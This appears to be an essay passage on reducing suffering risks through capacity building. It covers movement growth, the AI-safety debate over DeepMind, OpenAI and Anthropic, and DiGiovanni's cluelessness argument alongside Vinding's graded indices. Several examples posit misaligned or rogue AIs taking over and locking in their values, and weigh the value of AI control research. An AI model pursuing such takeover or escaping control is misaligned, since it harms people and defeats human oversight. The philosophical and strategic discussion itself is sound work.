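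A growing s-risk movement might attract a more dangerous kind of recruit. DiGiovanni worries about people who adopt suffering-focused ethics and then try to reduce as much suffering as they can based on their own flawed model of the world. Colleagues would probably notice such a person in a field of fewer than 50 people but might not in a field of 5,000, and one person can do a lot of damage. Bergal counts the actions of Sam Bankman-Fried among the substantial negatives of the work on global catastrophic risks. Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire convicted of fraud in 2023, had been one of the main donors to effective altruism, the movement that produced much of that work.

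Growth also makes a movement more visible. According to *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction*, the field already suffers from its association with particular ethical views and from a perceived conflict with other moral aims. If the public first heard of the field through its most extreme member, people might stay hostile to it for a long time.

MATS replies that a programme can grow and still be selective. It advertises mainly where people already worry about catastrophic risks from AI, pays much less than an industry internship, and asks applicants difficult questions about AI safety. A month into the in-person phase, scholars must write down which threat their project addresses and how it would help. MATS also tells them to "download but don't defer" when learning how their mentors see the world. These precautions are sensible, but the evidence that they work comes mostly from the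 programme itself. The precautions would also be harder to copy in a mass movement, which by definition lets most people in.

Gabriel Alfour of the campaign group ControlAI thinks that the fear of attention has done harm. In *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (2026), Alfour recalls that some people warned the group about "downside risks" and advised it to talk about current issues instead. ControlAI ignored them and briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year, and 112 have backed its campaign on extinction risk and superintelligence. This is good evidence that talking plainly about a strange risk need not provoke ridicule, but it is weaker evidence about s-risks. Extinction would kill the lawmakers' own constituents, whereas most victims of an s-risk would be animals or digital minds that don't yet exist. Support also tends to become visible sooner than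 a backlash does.

### Bids for influence provoke rivals

DiGiovanni imagines one group lobbying governments against space exploration to reduce s-risks, while another lobbies for it because it wants an advanced civilisation to spread across the galaxy. If each group spends 10 units and their efforts cancel out, the law stays the same and each is 10 units worse off than if both had agreed to do nothing. The s-risk group could end up even worse off, since its opponents may be richer and may not have organised until someone attacked their plans.

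The same can happen when people promote values. A campaign to give suffering priority may prompt others to campaign for the opposite, and at present far more people would join the other side.

DiGiovanni's remedy is to seek kinds of influence that rivals would also welcome. Advocates could present neglected arguments and thought experiments in a way that open-minded people appreciate even if they reach different conclusions. That seems right for ideas, which people can share, but it is harder with positions of power. Only one person can run a regulator, so appointing an s-risk researcher means turning away somebody else.

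Baumann (2020), in *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks*, suggests that building influence slowly, through investment and movement building, may be easier than changing what happens soon, when rigid systems may already be in place. A slow build-up may also alarm fewer rivals. But where rivals are already racing, as in AI, anyone who joins late and builds influence slowly may end up with none.

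### Did AI safety build the companies it feared?

The best-documented debate about capacity building going wrong took place in 2026 in the comments on Bergal's post, and it concerned AI safety, not s-risks. Bergal had argued that capacity building was massively underrated and that many people about to join safety teams would do more good by founding organisations that recruit and train others. Bergal reasoned that persuading one equally talented friend to spend a career on a problem is worth about as much as a second career of your own. Bergal's team gave away more than $150 million in 2025 based on arguments like this.

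One commenter replied that, loosely speaking, earlier efforts to build capacity against existential risk had led to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The commenter wasn't sure that these companies should count, but wrote that if they do, capacity building has "probably been strongly net negative to date". The history shows why someone might think this. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they feared that Google, which had bought DeepMind, would control advanced AI. Some OpenAI staff left to found Anthropic in 2021, citing safety as one reason. Each new company also gave the others a competitor.

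Bergal answers that anyone who blames capacity building for speeding up the AI companies should also credit it with the whole movement concerned about catastrophic risks. Had neither happened, Bergal thinks, the world would have reached the same dangers less aware of them and with less time to prepare usefully. Bergal also expects any acceleration from future programmes to be much smaller, because so much money and talent now go into AI for other reasons.

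Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, agrees that the benefits must be counted as broadly as the costs. The benefits include a long public record of early concern about the problem, and a body of thought that people now draw on when deciding what to do about AI. Habryka thinks these may outweigh the acceleration, but he finds it "pretty plausible" that the net effect is negative.

Counting all of the movement's benefits and harms is fair, but it does little to settle the disagreement. If the benefits lie between 500 and 1,500 units and the harms between 400 and 1,400, the difference could be anything from −900 to +1,100. Each benefit or harm added to the count brings its own uncertainty, and nobody can observe the world in which the movement never existed. Someone choosing a programme to fund today also needs to know what that programme would add.

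Habryka thinks the biggest problem is that some capacity building undermines what other capacity building has achieved, so some of it is predictably extremely good and some predictably extremely bad. He has no one-sentence test for telling them apart, but his best short answer is to look at the incentives people will face. He thinks it is bad to funnel people into places that reward them for building more powerful AI or becoming powerful themselves, and good to put them where their main incentive is to help others understand the situation accurately. He expects exceptions within each class, but says he would be happy to register predictions about the classes as a whole.

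Habryka hasn't shown that such predictions come true, and his test favours the kind of work he does himself. Bergal's judgment is open to the same doubt, since Bergal's job is to fund capacity building. Still, they differ less than their argument about the past suggests. Bergal also recommends judging programmes one by one, and names ways they do harm, such as misrepresenting ideas to a wide audience or empowering people who make the field worse.

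A researcher who writes public essays on the causes of future suffering would pass Habryka's test, but one who joins an AI company to have influence there later would be suspect. This is awkward for s-risk work, because CLR might find the second researcher very useful.

### The ratio defence

Another commenter worried that training programmes supply AI companies with people who speed up AI. Someone replied with invented figures to show why this might not matter. Suppose 10,000 researchers work on AI capabilities and 1,000 on safety, a ratio of 10 to 1. If a training programme adds 500 people to each group, the totals become 10,500 and 1,500, a ratio of 7 to 1, which the person replying called much better.

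The real split seems to be far more favourable than half and half. The same commenter cited an analysis of MATS alumni in which 49 percent were working or interning on alignment or control, 29 percent were doing alignment research independently, and 1.4 percent were working on capabilities. That is about 3 people in capabilities for every 100 employed in safety. A later comment from someone at MATS gave a ratio of 8 to 1 in favour of safety, or more than 12 per 100.

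But the ratio is too easy to improve. It falls whenever a programme sends fewer than ten people into capabilities for each one it sends into safety. A programme that sent 900 people into capabilities and 100 into safety would bring the totals to 10,900 and 1,100, or 9.9 to 1, and pass. Yet if the danger depends on how soon powerful AI arrives, those 900 people matter however many other people work on safety.

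A better question is how much good one safety researcher does compared with the harm one capabilities researcher does. In 2023 MATS estimated that one more of its typical scholars working on safety would offset the harm of 5 to 10 more typical capabilities researchers, because most capabilities researchers work on things like image generation and because safety has more easy problems left. If so, a programme breaks even when 83 to 91 percent of its graduates go into capabilities and the rest into safety. A commenter from MATS now thinks the number offset is closer to 100, which raises the break-even point to 99 percent. Almost any programme looks safe under these estimates, so they deserve more scrutiny than the share of graduates who go into capabilities. The estimate is a judgment rather than a measurement, and it has grown at least tenfold in about three years.

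Headcounts also give everyone equal weight, when the worst harm may come from a few unusual people. The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would add only a couple of dozen people to the 10,000, but the criticism of capacity building is mostly about them. One participant in the thread also argued that alignment methods which work only on today's systems might speed up AI without helping to control much smarter ones. On that view, some people counted as working on safety should be counted among those speeding up AI.

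The ratio defence has a more basic problem when applied to s-risks. It depends on additional safety researchers being beneficial, but DiGiovanni doubts that alignment work robustly reduces s-risks. Alignment work could put powerful AI in the hands of malevolent people or make a near miss more likely. Someone who mainly wants to prevent astronomical suffering may therefore not know whether adding people on either side of the ratio is good or bad.

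### Selective sharing, slow growth and small networks

People who want only safe capacity have three main ways to lower the chance of misuse, and each of them costs something.

Selective sharing means showing research only to those likely to use it well. Of the two main s-risk organisations, CLR keeps some of its work private, while the Center for Reducing Suffering (2025) makes its books and essays free to everyone. This difference may partly reflect what they study, since an essay on the ethics of suffering would help an extortionist much less than an analysis of threats would.

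Keeping a study secret limits the criticism it receives. Suppose its conclusion is 70 percent likely to be right if it is published, because outsiders can find mistakes, and 65 percent likely if only a few colleagues see it. By the earlier formula, the study is worth 20 units published and 15 private. Suppose also that misuse would make the study worth −60 units, and that only publication exposes it to misuse. If the probability of misuse is *m*, publishing is worth 20 − 80*m* units, so secrecy is better only if *m* is above 6.25 percent. If outside criticism did not improve accuracy, any risk of misuse would justify secrecy.

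The value of criticism depends on the subject. A judgment about whether an intervention does more good than harm may gain a lot from a thousand extra readers, because one of them could spot the consideration that reverses it, while a technical recipe may gain little. CLR's private work includes research on when interventions are safe to carry out, and a small group might share a blind spot on that sort of question. The argument about AI safety happened because Bergal published the case for capacity building where people who disagreed could answer it.

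Slow growth gives an organisation time to get to know its recruits. Suppose it cuts the chance of misuse from 20 to 5 percent. With *L* at 60, the expected value rises from 4 to 16. If the delay also creates a 40 percent chance that a lock-in event comes first and makes the capacity useless, the expected value falls to 9.6, which is still better than 4. Slow growth is the worse choice only if that chance is above 75 percent. This threshold would be much lower if slow growth reduced misuse by less.

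MATS thinks more careful, less parallel research would be prudent if advanced AI were a long way off, but it expects advanced AI fairly soon, so it tries to grow the field as fast as is prudent. A commenter on Bergal's post guessed that perhaps half of those who started on AI safety in the following year would never catch up with AI systems in research ability. If that is right, researchers who are trained slowly may find that the jobs they trained for no longer exist. Bergal thinks the delay before people contribute need not be long, having seen many do useful work within a year of getting involved.

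Small trusted networks make it easier to notice when somebody's aims have changed, and they leak less information. But they concentrate the damage if their members have misjudged someone, and outsiders can't easily correct the group's mistakes. Bergal expects capacity building to go well when "thoughtful, high-context individuals" do it, which is plausible, but nearly every small group would describe itself that way. The stable community Baumann hopes for need not be closed, and to keep refining its ideas, it probably has to let in some people who disagree with it.

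Saving money avoids most of these problems, because it neither promotes an ideology nor spreads knowledge of how to make threats. Baumann calls saving and investing "a particularly robust strategy" for people who aren't yet in a good position to shape the long-term future. He adds in a note that the people who act later must care about s-risks. Anthony DiGiovanni denies that even saving is robust, more because people can foresee so little than because the money could be misused.

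### Leaving repairs to successors

Because today's capacity building might still backfire, Michael St. Jules has proposed that its builders also try to empower successors who would repair the damage. In the example, successors who could undo half of any harm would reduce *L* from 60 to 30, which would raise the break-even chance of misuse from 25 to 40 percent.

This works best for harms that develop slowly and leave people free to respond. A training programme that has drifted from its purpose can lose its funding, and a movement with a bad reputation can apologise and change its leaders. But successors can't repair a harm that has become irreversible by the time they know what to do about it. For example, they can't recall a published method for controlling AI after a dictator has used it to take power permanently.

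The worst harms are also likely to be the permanent ones, which makes repair worth less than the average suggests. Suppose half of misuses cause a harm of 10 that successors can undo completely, and the other half cause a permanent harm of 110. The average harm is still 60, but repairing every reparable harm lowers it only to 55 and raises the break-even chance of misuse from 25 to about 27 percent.

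The proposal also needs successors who still want to prevent suffering. When capacity goes wrong, it will often be because people with other aims took it over, and those people would be in charge of fixing it.

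## The case that no form of capacity is robust

Anthony DiGiovanni, who works at CLR, thinks that even researchers who do about as much as anyone can to prevent misuse have no good reason to believe that their work will do more good than harm. This would apply to someone who lives on savings, studies quietly and shows the results to a dozen trusted colleagues. DiGiovanni set out the argument in a series of essays in 2025, building on work by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and Andreas Mogensen about choosing between actions whose long-run effects nobody can foresee.

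### Beliefs without a single probability

An action's effects continue long after anyone can trace them. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) retells the story of Johann Kühberger, a church musician in Passau who told his successor that, as a boy, he had saved the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube.

People can choose rationally without knowing how things will turn out, because calculating an expected value only takes probabilities. Mogensen worries that the evidence often doesn't support any particular probability. One example, from a 2016 paper by Greaves, is a charity that gives out bed nets against malaria. There is some reason to think that saving children's lives will make the future population larger, and some reason to think it will make it smaller. It is even harder to say whether a larger population would be good. Any exact probability that bed nets will improve the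 long-run future, such as 53 percent, would therefore be arbitrary.

Greaves suggests that when the evidence is this incomplete, a rational person's beliefs may be just as imprecise. Philosophers represent such beliefs with a set of probability distributions, called a representor. Each distribution makes the beliefs exact in a way the evidence allows. For example, the advocate who could say only that a moral circle campaign had a probability between 0.5 and 0.8 of working has a representor with one distribution for each number in that range.

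DiGiovanni claims that the evidence doesn't single out any of those numbers, so there is no correct one for the advocate to find by thinking harder about the same evidence. Averaging them doesn't solve the problem, because an average needs weights and the advocate has no better grounds for one set than for another.

### The maximality rule

With a representor, each distribution gives its own expected value, so the advocate needs a rule for choosing when they disagree. The maximality rule is to prefer A to B only if A has the higher expected value under every distribution. If *R* is the representor and ≻ stands for preference,

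A ≻ B if and only if EV_P(A) > EV_P(B) for every *P* in *R*

For someone with precise beliefs, *R* contains a single distribution and the rule is the same as maximising expected value.

As before, the campaign's expected value is 300*p* − 200, where *p* is its chance of working. Suppose the advocate could add a safeguard that raises its value by 5 units whatever happens.

| Option | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.6 | *p* = 0.8 |
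|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Campaign | −50 | −20 | +40 |
| Campaign with safeguard | −45 | −15 | +45 |

The campaign is worse than doing nothing when *p* is 0.5 and better when *p* is 0.8, so the advocate has no reason to prefer either. But the campaign with the safeguard is better than the campaign without it at every value of *p*, even though their ranges overlap almost completely. Imprecise beliefs therefore still allow some comparisons, because the advocate only needs to know which option is better under each distribution, not how good either is.

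The safeguard also shows how an indeterminate value differs from a value of zero. If the campaign were worth exactly zero, adding 5 units would make it worth doing. Since its value is indeterminate, adding 5 units only moves the range from between −50 and +40 to between −45 and +45, and the advocate still can't say whether to go ahead. Philosophers call this insensitivity to mild sweetening. Only an improvement of more than 50 units would settle the question.

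This is why DiGiovanni denies that weak evidence is always better than none. If everything else is indeterminate, weak evidence, like the safeguard, is too small an improvement to change the verdict.

Mogensen applies the rule to two charities. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 to grant a wish to a seriously ill child, while the Against Malaria Foundation can save a young child's life for about $4,500. Mogensen argues that someone who wanted only to do the most good, and who counted all the long-run effects, need not prefer one to the other.

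As Mogensen acknowledges, the rule has a drawback when there are more than two options, because it can permit one that no distribution ranks first. Suppose A is worth 100 if some event happens, B is worth 100 if it doesn't, and C is worth 40 either way. If the distributions give the event probabilities from 0.3 to 0.7, the better of A and B always has an expected value of at least 50, yet C is permissible because neither A nor B beats it under every distribution. A rival rule would exclude C by allowing only options that come first under at least one distribution, but the two rules always give the same result when someone is choosing between a single action and doing nothing.

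### Possibilities nobody has thought of

Mogensen is undecided about bed nets for reasons that people already know about. DiGiovanni adds the problem of unawareness, which means not having conceived of some possibilities that bear on a choice, or having conceived of them only coarsely.

Coarse conception is a problem even for familiar scenarios. "A misaligned AI takes over" covers some worlds in which the AI runs vast numbers of suffering simulations and others in which it runs none. Giving the scenario a single value requires estimating how likely each of these worlds is. Dividing it into narrower scenarios helps a little, but there are soon too many to go through, and each is still vague about what matters most.

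An action may also be affected by considerations that nobody has thought of. DiGiovanni argues that we can't assume these are as likely to favour the action as to count against it, and so cancel out, because that assumption fails as soon as someone discovers one of them. Suppose an advocate for digital minds realises that public sympathy for AIs could make it easier for a misaligned AI to gain power. Whether the advocate should now expect the undiscovered considerations to be unfavourable too depends on how people come to notice things, which in turn depends on their interests, reading and friends. The advocate knows that the considerations found so far are a biased sample, but doesn't know the direction of the bias.

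This directly challenges Tomasik's hope that Andrew, the blood donor in his example, could use enough past discoveries to predict what the next ones will be like. A hundred discoveries shrink the standard error, but they don't reduce bias in how Andrew made them.

DiGiovanni thinks people can make everyday choices despite unawareness. Someone eating a sandwich can't list everything that might go wrong, but they understand roughly how sandwiches work and have eaten many without disaster. We have no such understanding or experience of a society run by superintelligent AIs, or of contact between civilisations that have settled different parts of space.

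DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, applies this to research on AI control, which means keeping AI systems from doing damage even if their goals are harmful. In one version of the example, the research makes it 2 percentage points less likely that rogue AIs will lock in their values. Of those 2 points, 1 goes to a future under benevolent people, 0.1 to a future under malevolent people, and 0.9 to everything else. A future under rogue AIs is worth 0.7 units, one under malevolent people is worth −0.2, and everything else is worth 0. If a future under benevolent people is worth *B*, the research changes the expected value by

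−0.02 × 0.7 + 0.01 × *B* − 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.01*B* − 0.0142

The result is +0.0058 when *B* is 2 and −0.0122 when *B* is 0.2, so whether the research helps depends on how much better benevolent people would be than rogue AIs, which nobody can say precisely. DiGiovanni deliberately made up all the numbers, arguing that nobody has grounds for narrowing their range much. Someone who cares mainly about suffering would assign these futures different values, but would find them just as hard to estimate.

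### A small chance of something much worse

In another of DiGiovanni's examples, the probabilities are exact and only the values are uncertain. There are three possible futures, one good, one middling and one terrible, and their order is not in doubt. An action takes probability from the middling future, moving 10 percent to the good one and 1 percent to the terrible one.

The action is ten times as likely to help as to harm, but whether its net effect is positive depends on how bad the terrible future is. Suppose the good future is 1 unit better than the middling one, and the terrible future could be anywhere from 1 to 20 units worse. If it is 1 unit worse, the net effect is 0.10 × 1 − 0.01 × 1 = +0.09. If it is 20 units worse, the net effect is 0.10 × 1 − 0.01 × 20 = −0.10. Under the maximality rule, nobody then has a reason to take the action or to refrain from it.

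The action goes from good to bad when the terrible future is 10 units worse. If we knew it was at most 9 units worse, the action would be robustly good, and if we knew it was at least 20 units worse, the action would be robustly bad. So vague values make a comparison impossible only when their range includes the point at which the answer changes.

People who worry about s-risks already believe that some futures contain suffering on an astronomical scale. They therefore have more reason than most to accept that a terrible future might be more than ten times as far below a middling one in value as a good future is above it. If that is possible, an organisation could be ten times as likely to make society more compassionate as to provoke a permanent conflict over values, and still be unable to say whether it was doing good.

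### Power for the right values

DiGiovanni uses these ideas to argue that neither kind of capacity is robust, starting with the high-footprint kind. The future seems to go better if your values have more power, almost whatever happens, which would make high-footprint capacity an unusually safe bet.

DiGiovanni objects that nobody can increase "the power of our values" directly. That power is made up of many narrower variables, including access to advanced AI, influence over governments and armies, the ability to spread ideas, bargaining leverage and the means to lock in values. Increasing one may reduce another or change something else that matters more. For example, helping the United States win a race to build advanced AI might give liberal democratic values more power but also raise the risk that the AI is misaligned. An s-risk movement could gain influence in one government and, in the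 process, lose the trust of the AI company that builds the decisive system.

Some of these effects are also too far in the future to forecast. The movement's values must still have power when a lock-in event happens, and they must survive whatever the movement's successors do with them. DiGiovanni doesn't think history resolves this question, for much the same reasons as with Tomasik's altruist in 1800.

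Bergal and Habryka disagree about whether building the AI safety movement did more good than harm, even though they can look back on how it turned out. People planning a movement against s-risks know far less about how theirs will turn out.

### Saving and studying

Low-footprint capacity, such as saving and private research, is harder to argue against. DiGiovanni accepts that it might lead successors to something valuable, but doubts that the possible gain outweighs the possible losses.

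Capacity building may stop somebody from doing something better. Suppose a researcher studies whether to campaign for digital minds and persuades a donor, Bob, to wait. Under one of the researcher's distributions, Bob's campaign would have prevented 80 units of suffering, and under another it would have caused 80. If the research is worth 20 units in other ways, its total value is −60 under the first distribution and +100 under the second. DiGiovanni points out that this can happen even though Bob's campaign was not robustly good. Stopping the campaign still counts as a loss under any distribution on which the campaign was a good gamble.

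The same can happen without anyone giving advice. A donor who saves money may set an example that leads others to save money they would have spent on something urgent. Someone who spends an evening thinking about the robustness of interventions instead of virtue ethics may be drawn years later to a worse intervention because it comes to mind more easily. DiGiovanni knows that these examples sound like nitpicking, but thinks they do because people focus on the effects they intend and imagine their future selves as perfectly consistent with their present ones.

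Capacity building may also have off-target effects on lock-in events. For example, a private study may influence which AI company its author later joins, and so which AI is built first. In comments on the argument, DiGiovanni calls such effects the core of the objection. We have only an extremely coarse understanding of what any real capacity-building project will lead to, and the project will very plausibly have large side effects on lock-in. If so, capacity building is no more robust than trying to influence lock-in directly.

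### Thinking more before crunch time

In another example, DiGiovanni assumes that none of these side effects occur. Someone will have to act at "crunch time", and until then they can either carry on as normal or spend time working out how to have a robustly positive impact.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group carrying on as normal would back an AI regulation worth −40 under one of the group's probability distributions and +60 under another. If the group studies the question first, it will instead find and carry out a project worth +10 under both. The project is robustly positive, since it beats doing nothing under every distribution, while the regulation is not. But the project is 50 units better than the regulation under the first distribution and 50 units worse under the second. Under the maximality rule, the group therefore has no reason to prefer the project, or to do the study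 that leads to it.

Good's theorem implies that this cannot happen to someone with precise beliefs. In DiGiovanni's example, the research uses no resources, and the researchers keep their values and find what they were looking for, but they still have no reason to begin. DiGiovanni calls the picture oversimplified and acknowledges that some other principle might justify thinking more.

The result depends on what the group does with its findings. It could decide in advance to back the regulation unless its research finds an option that is better under every distribution. Studying could then never leave it worse off under any distribution, and would leave it better off whenever it found such an option. The group in the example risks losing 50 units only because it gives up the regulation for a project when it can't tell which is better. Following this policy takes discipline, since the group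 would have to ignore the project worth +10. But it shows that imprecise beliefs alone don't make free research a bad bet, so the objection to quiet research has to rest on its side effects.

### What to do if the argument is right

DiGiovanni doesn't recommend doing nothing, because that also has long-run effects, which are just as hard to compare with those of anything else. A donor who accepts the argument has no impartial reason to prefer funding capacity building to keeping the money, or the reverse.

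The argument concerns only impartial altruism, which tries to weigh the consequences for everyone, everywhere and at all times. Other reasons for acting, such as honesty, compassion and care for particular people, still apply. If DiGiovanni is right, a researcher can't justify the work by saying that it will probably reduce suffering overall, but can still continue it because the subject is interesting or because colleagues depend on the results.

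DiGiovanni claims that there are weighty reasons for and against capacity building and no principled way to balance them. The same is true of doing more research, which DiGiovanni thinks we must judge by what we know now, not by what the research might later reveal. The claim is not that unknown effects are mostly harmful, since that would make capacity building determinately worse than doing nothing.

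### The argument as restated in 2026

In June 2026, DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, restated the argument in three premises:

1. **Normative.** To prefer A to B on impartial grounds, you must in some sense expect that an idealised version of yourself, able to add up all the possible consequences, would give A the higher expected value.
2. **Conceptual.** If your understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, you have no grounds for expecting that value to be higher, lower or the same. You should then neither assign precise expected values nor force yourself to make a best guess.
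3. **Empirical.** Our understanding of the consequences is that coarse for every pair of actions.

It follows that nobody has an impartial justification for preferring any action to any other.

The first premise doesn't require anyone to know what the idealised self would conclude. For example, an idealised self might know enough physics to predict a coin toss, but someone who has no idea which side it would predict can still reasonably say that the chance of heads is one half.

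DiGiovanni is least sure of the normative premise and the rejection of best guesses, and thinks criticism of those would be the most useful. What people should do also depends on which premise they reject. Those who think they may set aside the consequences they can't assess should arguably work on present-day problems. Those who think they must make a best guess about everything should include even the most speculative considerations. Those who accept the first two premises but think that cautious steps such as saving are justified without arbitrary judgments should take those steps instead of more popular ones.

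A defender of low-footprint capacity, such as a savings account, needs that last position. They can agree with DiGiovanni about what kind of justification an action requires, and about campaigns and mass movements, but still deny that the third premise is true of a savings account.

### From coarse knowledge to no comparison

The third premise is the argument's weakest. Few people would deny that we have only a coarse idea of the side effects of saving or research, but it doesn't follow that we can't compare these options with doing nothing.

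Suppose the side effects of the earlier research programme, whose intended benefit is worth 20 units, could be worth anything from −5 to +5, and we have no idea where in that range they fall. The programme's total value then lies between 15 and 25, so it is still robustly better than doing nothing. If the side effects could be worth anything from −30 to +30, the total would lie between −10 and +50, and we couldn't determine whether the programme is better than doing nothing. The argument therefore works only if the side effects are large compared with the intended benefit, as well as unpredictable. DiGiovanni finds this very plausible, but nobody has measured either the side effects or the benefit.

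Keeping a capacity-building project small or private makes it more robust only if this reduces its side effects proportionally more than its benefits. A study that nobody reads has few side effects but also few benefits. Privacy may reduce side effects more, because it prevents imitation and public backlash while letting the researchers keep what they have learned. But the findings are useful only when someone acts on them, and that action may have large side effects of its own.

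A defender of capacity building can reply that a patient can reasonably expect a good doctor's treatment to help without knowing what it will be or why it works. Similarly, today's researchers may expect well-informed successors to choose well without knowing what they will choose. The comparison is weakened by the fact that patients can see how previous patients fared, while nobody has a record of successful interventions against s-risks. Still, it answers the objection that we must understand an intervention ourselves before we can value the capacity to find it.

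It is also hard to decide which distributions belong in the representor. Under the maximality rule, we can't prefer a project if it does harm on even one of them. In the example with three futures, the action is robustly good if we allow the terrible future to be at most 9 units worse, but the comparison is indeterminate if we allow up to 20. DiGiovanni objects that precise probabilities are arbitrary, but concedes that the endpoints of a range are arbitrary too. It is fair to reply that a vague range reflects vague evidence better than a single number does, and the exact endpoints don't matter if the range extends well beyond zero in both directions. But people disagree about whether the range for saving money or studying privately reaches zero at all.

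Greaves and MacAskill would keep the range narrower. They don't think any reasonable set of beliefs includes a distribution on which $100 spent on reducing risks from AI saves only 0.001 lives in expectation. DiGiovanni thinks this greatly understates how badly such work could backfire. The dispute over AI safety's part in founding the AI companies gives some support to that view, but much less to the idea that a private savings account could backfire as badly. A merely conceivable consideration, like the evening not spent on virtue ethics, would need a more detailed mechanism to justify a wide range.

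Some people reject the argument because of what it implies. A commenter asked DiGiovanni whether it was really indeterminate if torturing one's family and friends would be better for overall welfare than giving $100 to a shrimp charity. DiGiovanni said yes, and added that conscience forbids the torture anyway. In the restatement, DiGiovanni argues that we can't simply see which action has better total consequences, because that depends on weighing an enormous number of possible effects, so we should put little trust in our intuitions about the total. This explains how we can be certain that torture is wrong while being unsure of its effects over millions of years. It won't persuade people who are more confident that torture makes the world worse than they are in any premise about representors.

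DiGiovanni accepts that a good enough argument about two specific actions could defeat the third premise, but says the burden of proof "seems quite high". That seems about right for movements and political influence, given how badly people have predicted the effects of both. For savings and private research, DiGiovanni has shown that a small footprint doesn't guarantee robustness, and that anyone who claims they are robust must explain why the side effects are smaller than the benefits. But the evidence that the side effects are large consists mainly of analogies with more ambitious projects.

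In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum held a competition for critiques of the argument and received 76 essays (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*). The judges were DiGiovanni, Mogensen and Jesse Clifton, who was formerly in CLR's leadership and whom DiGiovanni credits with some of the argument's main points. Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, questions whether maximality is the right rule, since one option might still be better than another to some degree when the distributions disagree (Vinding 2026, *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*).

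## The case for comparing strategies by degree

Magnus Vinding accepts much of DiGiovanni's argument. He thinks people underestimate how little they know about the far future, and he expects any capacity-building strategy to have large off-target effects. But he still thinks we have some impartial reason to prefer some strategies to others. He would bet on research and flexible resources such as money and capable people.

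Vinding co-founded the Center for Reducing Suffering with Tobias Baumann in 2020 and, according to his *About* page, left in 2026 to do independent research. He had published a defence of research in 2022, before this dispute. His August 2026 essay added an argument about how to compare options when the probability distributions in a representor conflict.

### Against unanimity

Vinding does not dispute the maximality rule when every distribution favours the same option. He objects to the further claim that, without unanimity, we have no impartial reason to favour either option. In that case the rule implies only that both are permissible, and an option can be permissible without being the one we have most reason to choose.

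Suppose a group of sentient beings faces a lifetime of torture. Doing nothing will certainly prevent none of it. The expected effect of acting ranges from adding a nanosecond of torture to preventing all of it, depending on which probability distribution we use. Under the maximality rule, we have no reason to prefer acting, because it would have to be better than doing nothing under every distribution, and under one it is very slightly worse.

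The rule's ranking can also change abruptly. Suppose an action's expected value ranges from −1 to 1,000. The rule gives no preference between the action and doing nothing, and this remains true if new evidence raises the upper end to 1,000,000. But if further evidence raises the lower end from −1 to +1, the action becomes strictly better. Vinding finds it implausible that the weaker evidence should settle the question while the stronger evidence has no effect.

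This problem is worse if the boundaries of a representor are vague, as DiGiovanni concedes they may be. It will then sometimes be unclear whether the lower end is above zero, and we must either choose a boundary arbitrarily or accept that it is indeterminate whether our preference is indeterminate.

Vinding thinks the same problem arises in ordinary life. Someone deciding whether to take basic precautions against injury can't rule out that we live in a computer simulation, or other exotic possibilities. If these count, the maximality rule may not even recommend the precautions. If we exclude them, the rule may recommend an action based on its effects over the next ten years but make no recommendation when we consider a slightly longer period, even though our evidence has hardly changed.

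DiGiovanni's *Should you go with your best guess?* accepts that the maximality rule permits a counterintuitively wide range of actions, but suggests that this is arguably the fault of impartial consequentialism's ambition rather than of the rule. That explanation is reasonable when the fate of the cosmos is at stake, but less convincing in the torture example, where the stakes are confined to one group and the rule still gives no guidance.

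The torture example may also mislead because most people who hear that an effect lies between a nanosecond and a lifetime will assume that the nanosecond is unlikely, and a representor contains no such information. One commenter on the essay argued that a distribution belongs in the representor only because the evidence fails to rule it out, so being an outlier doesn't make it less credible. If we thought it less plausible than the others, we should have left it out.

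Vinding replies that we can already tell plausible distributions from implausible ones, and that it would be surprising if plausibility had only two levels. This seems right, since a vague boundary suggests that plausibility declines gradually. But a rule that used these levels would need to weigh distributions against one another, and DiGiovanni's original objection was that nobody has good grounds for such weights.

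### Two indices

Graded comparison means judging one option better than another to some degree, even when the distributions favor different options. Vinding offers two simple ways to do this but doesn't claim that either is the best available.

The first compares an action A with doing nothing, which counts as zero. If A's expected value ranges from *l*, which is below zero, to *u*, which is above it, then

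D(A) = midpoint / half-width = (*l* + *u*) / (*u* − *l*)

D also equals the share of the range above zero minus the share below zero. It is 1 if the whole range is above zero and −1 if the whole range is below. The index therefore agrees with the maximality rule whenever that rule ranks one strategy above another, and it gives a degree of preference when the rule does not.

Applied to the invented examples from earlier, it gives these results:

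| Option | Range of expected value | Maximality rule | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research worth 20, side effects up to 5 either way | 15 to 25 | Better than nothing | 1 |
| The same, side effects up to 30 | −10 to 50 | No preference | 0.67 |
| Research that persuades Bob to delay his campaign | −60 to 100 | No preference | 0.25 |
| Research worth 20, side effects up to 2,000 | −1,980 to 2,020 | No preference | 0.01 |
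| Moral circle campaign | −50 to 40 | No preference | −0.11 |
| The same campaign with a safeguard worth 5 | −45 to 45 | No preference | 0 |

The case for research weakens gradually as its side effects become more uncertain, instead of disappearing at a particular point. The safeguard now makes a difference too, raising the campaign's score from −0.11 to 0.

D can't rank several actions against one another. An action worth between 1 and 2 units scores 1, while an action worth between −1 and a billion scores slightly less, though almost anyone would choose the second. Vinding's other index therefore compares two options directly:

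CD(A, B) = (midpoint of A − midpoint of B) / (half-width of A + half-width of B)

If one option is better under every distribution, he ignores this formula and counts that option as fully better. Otherwise, a positive result favours A and a negative one favours B.

Suppose A's expected value ranges from −1 to 100, B's ranges from −100 to 1, and neither is better under every distribution. The midpoints are 49.5 and −49.5, and each half-width is 50.5, so

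CD(A, B) = (49.5 + 49.5) / (50.5 + 50.5) = 99/101 ≈ 0.98

The maximality rule has no preference here, whereas the index favours A almost as strongly as it can.

Vinding defends the midpoint on the grounds that it minimizes the largest possible error. Any other point would lean towards optimism or pessimism. He admits that the choice is somewhat arbitrary but thinks requiring unanimity is more arbitrary.

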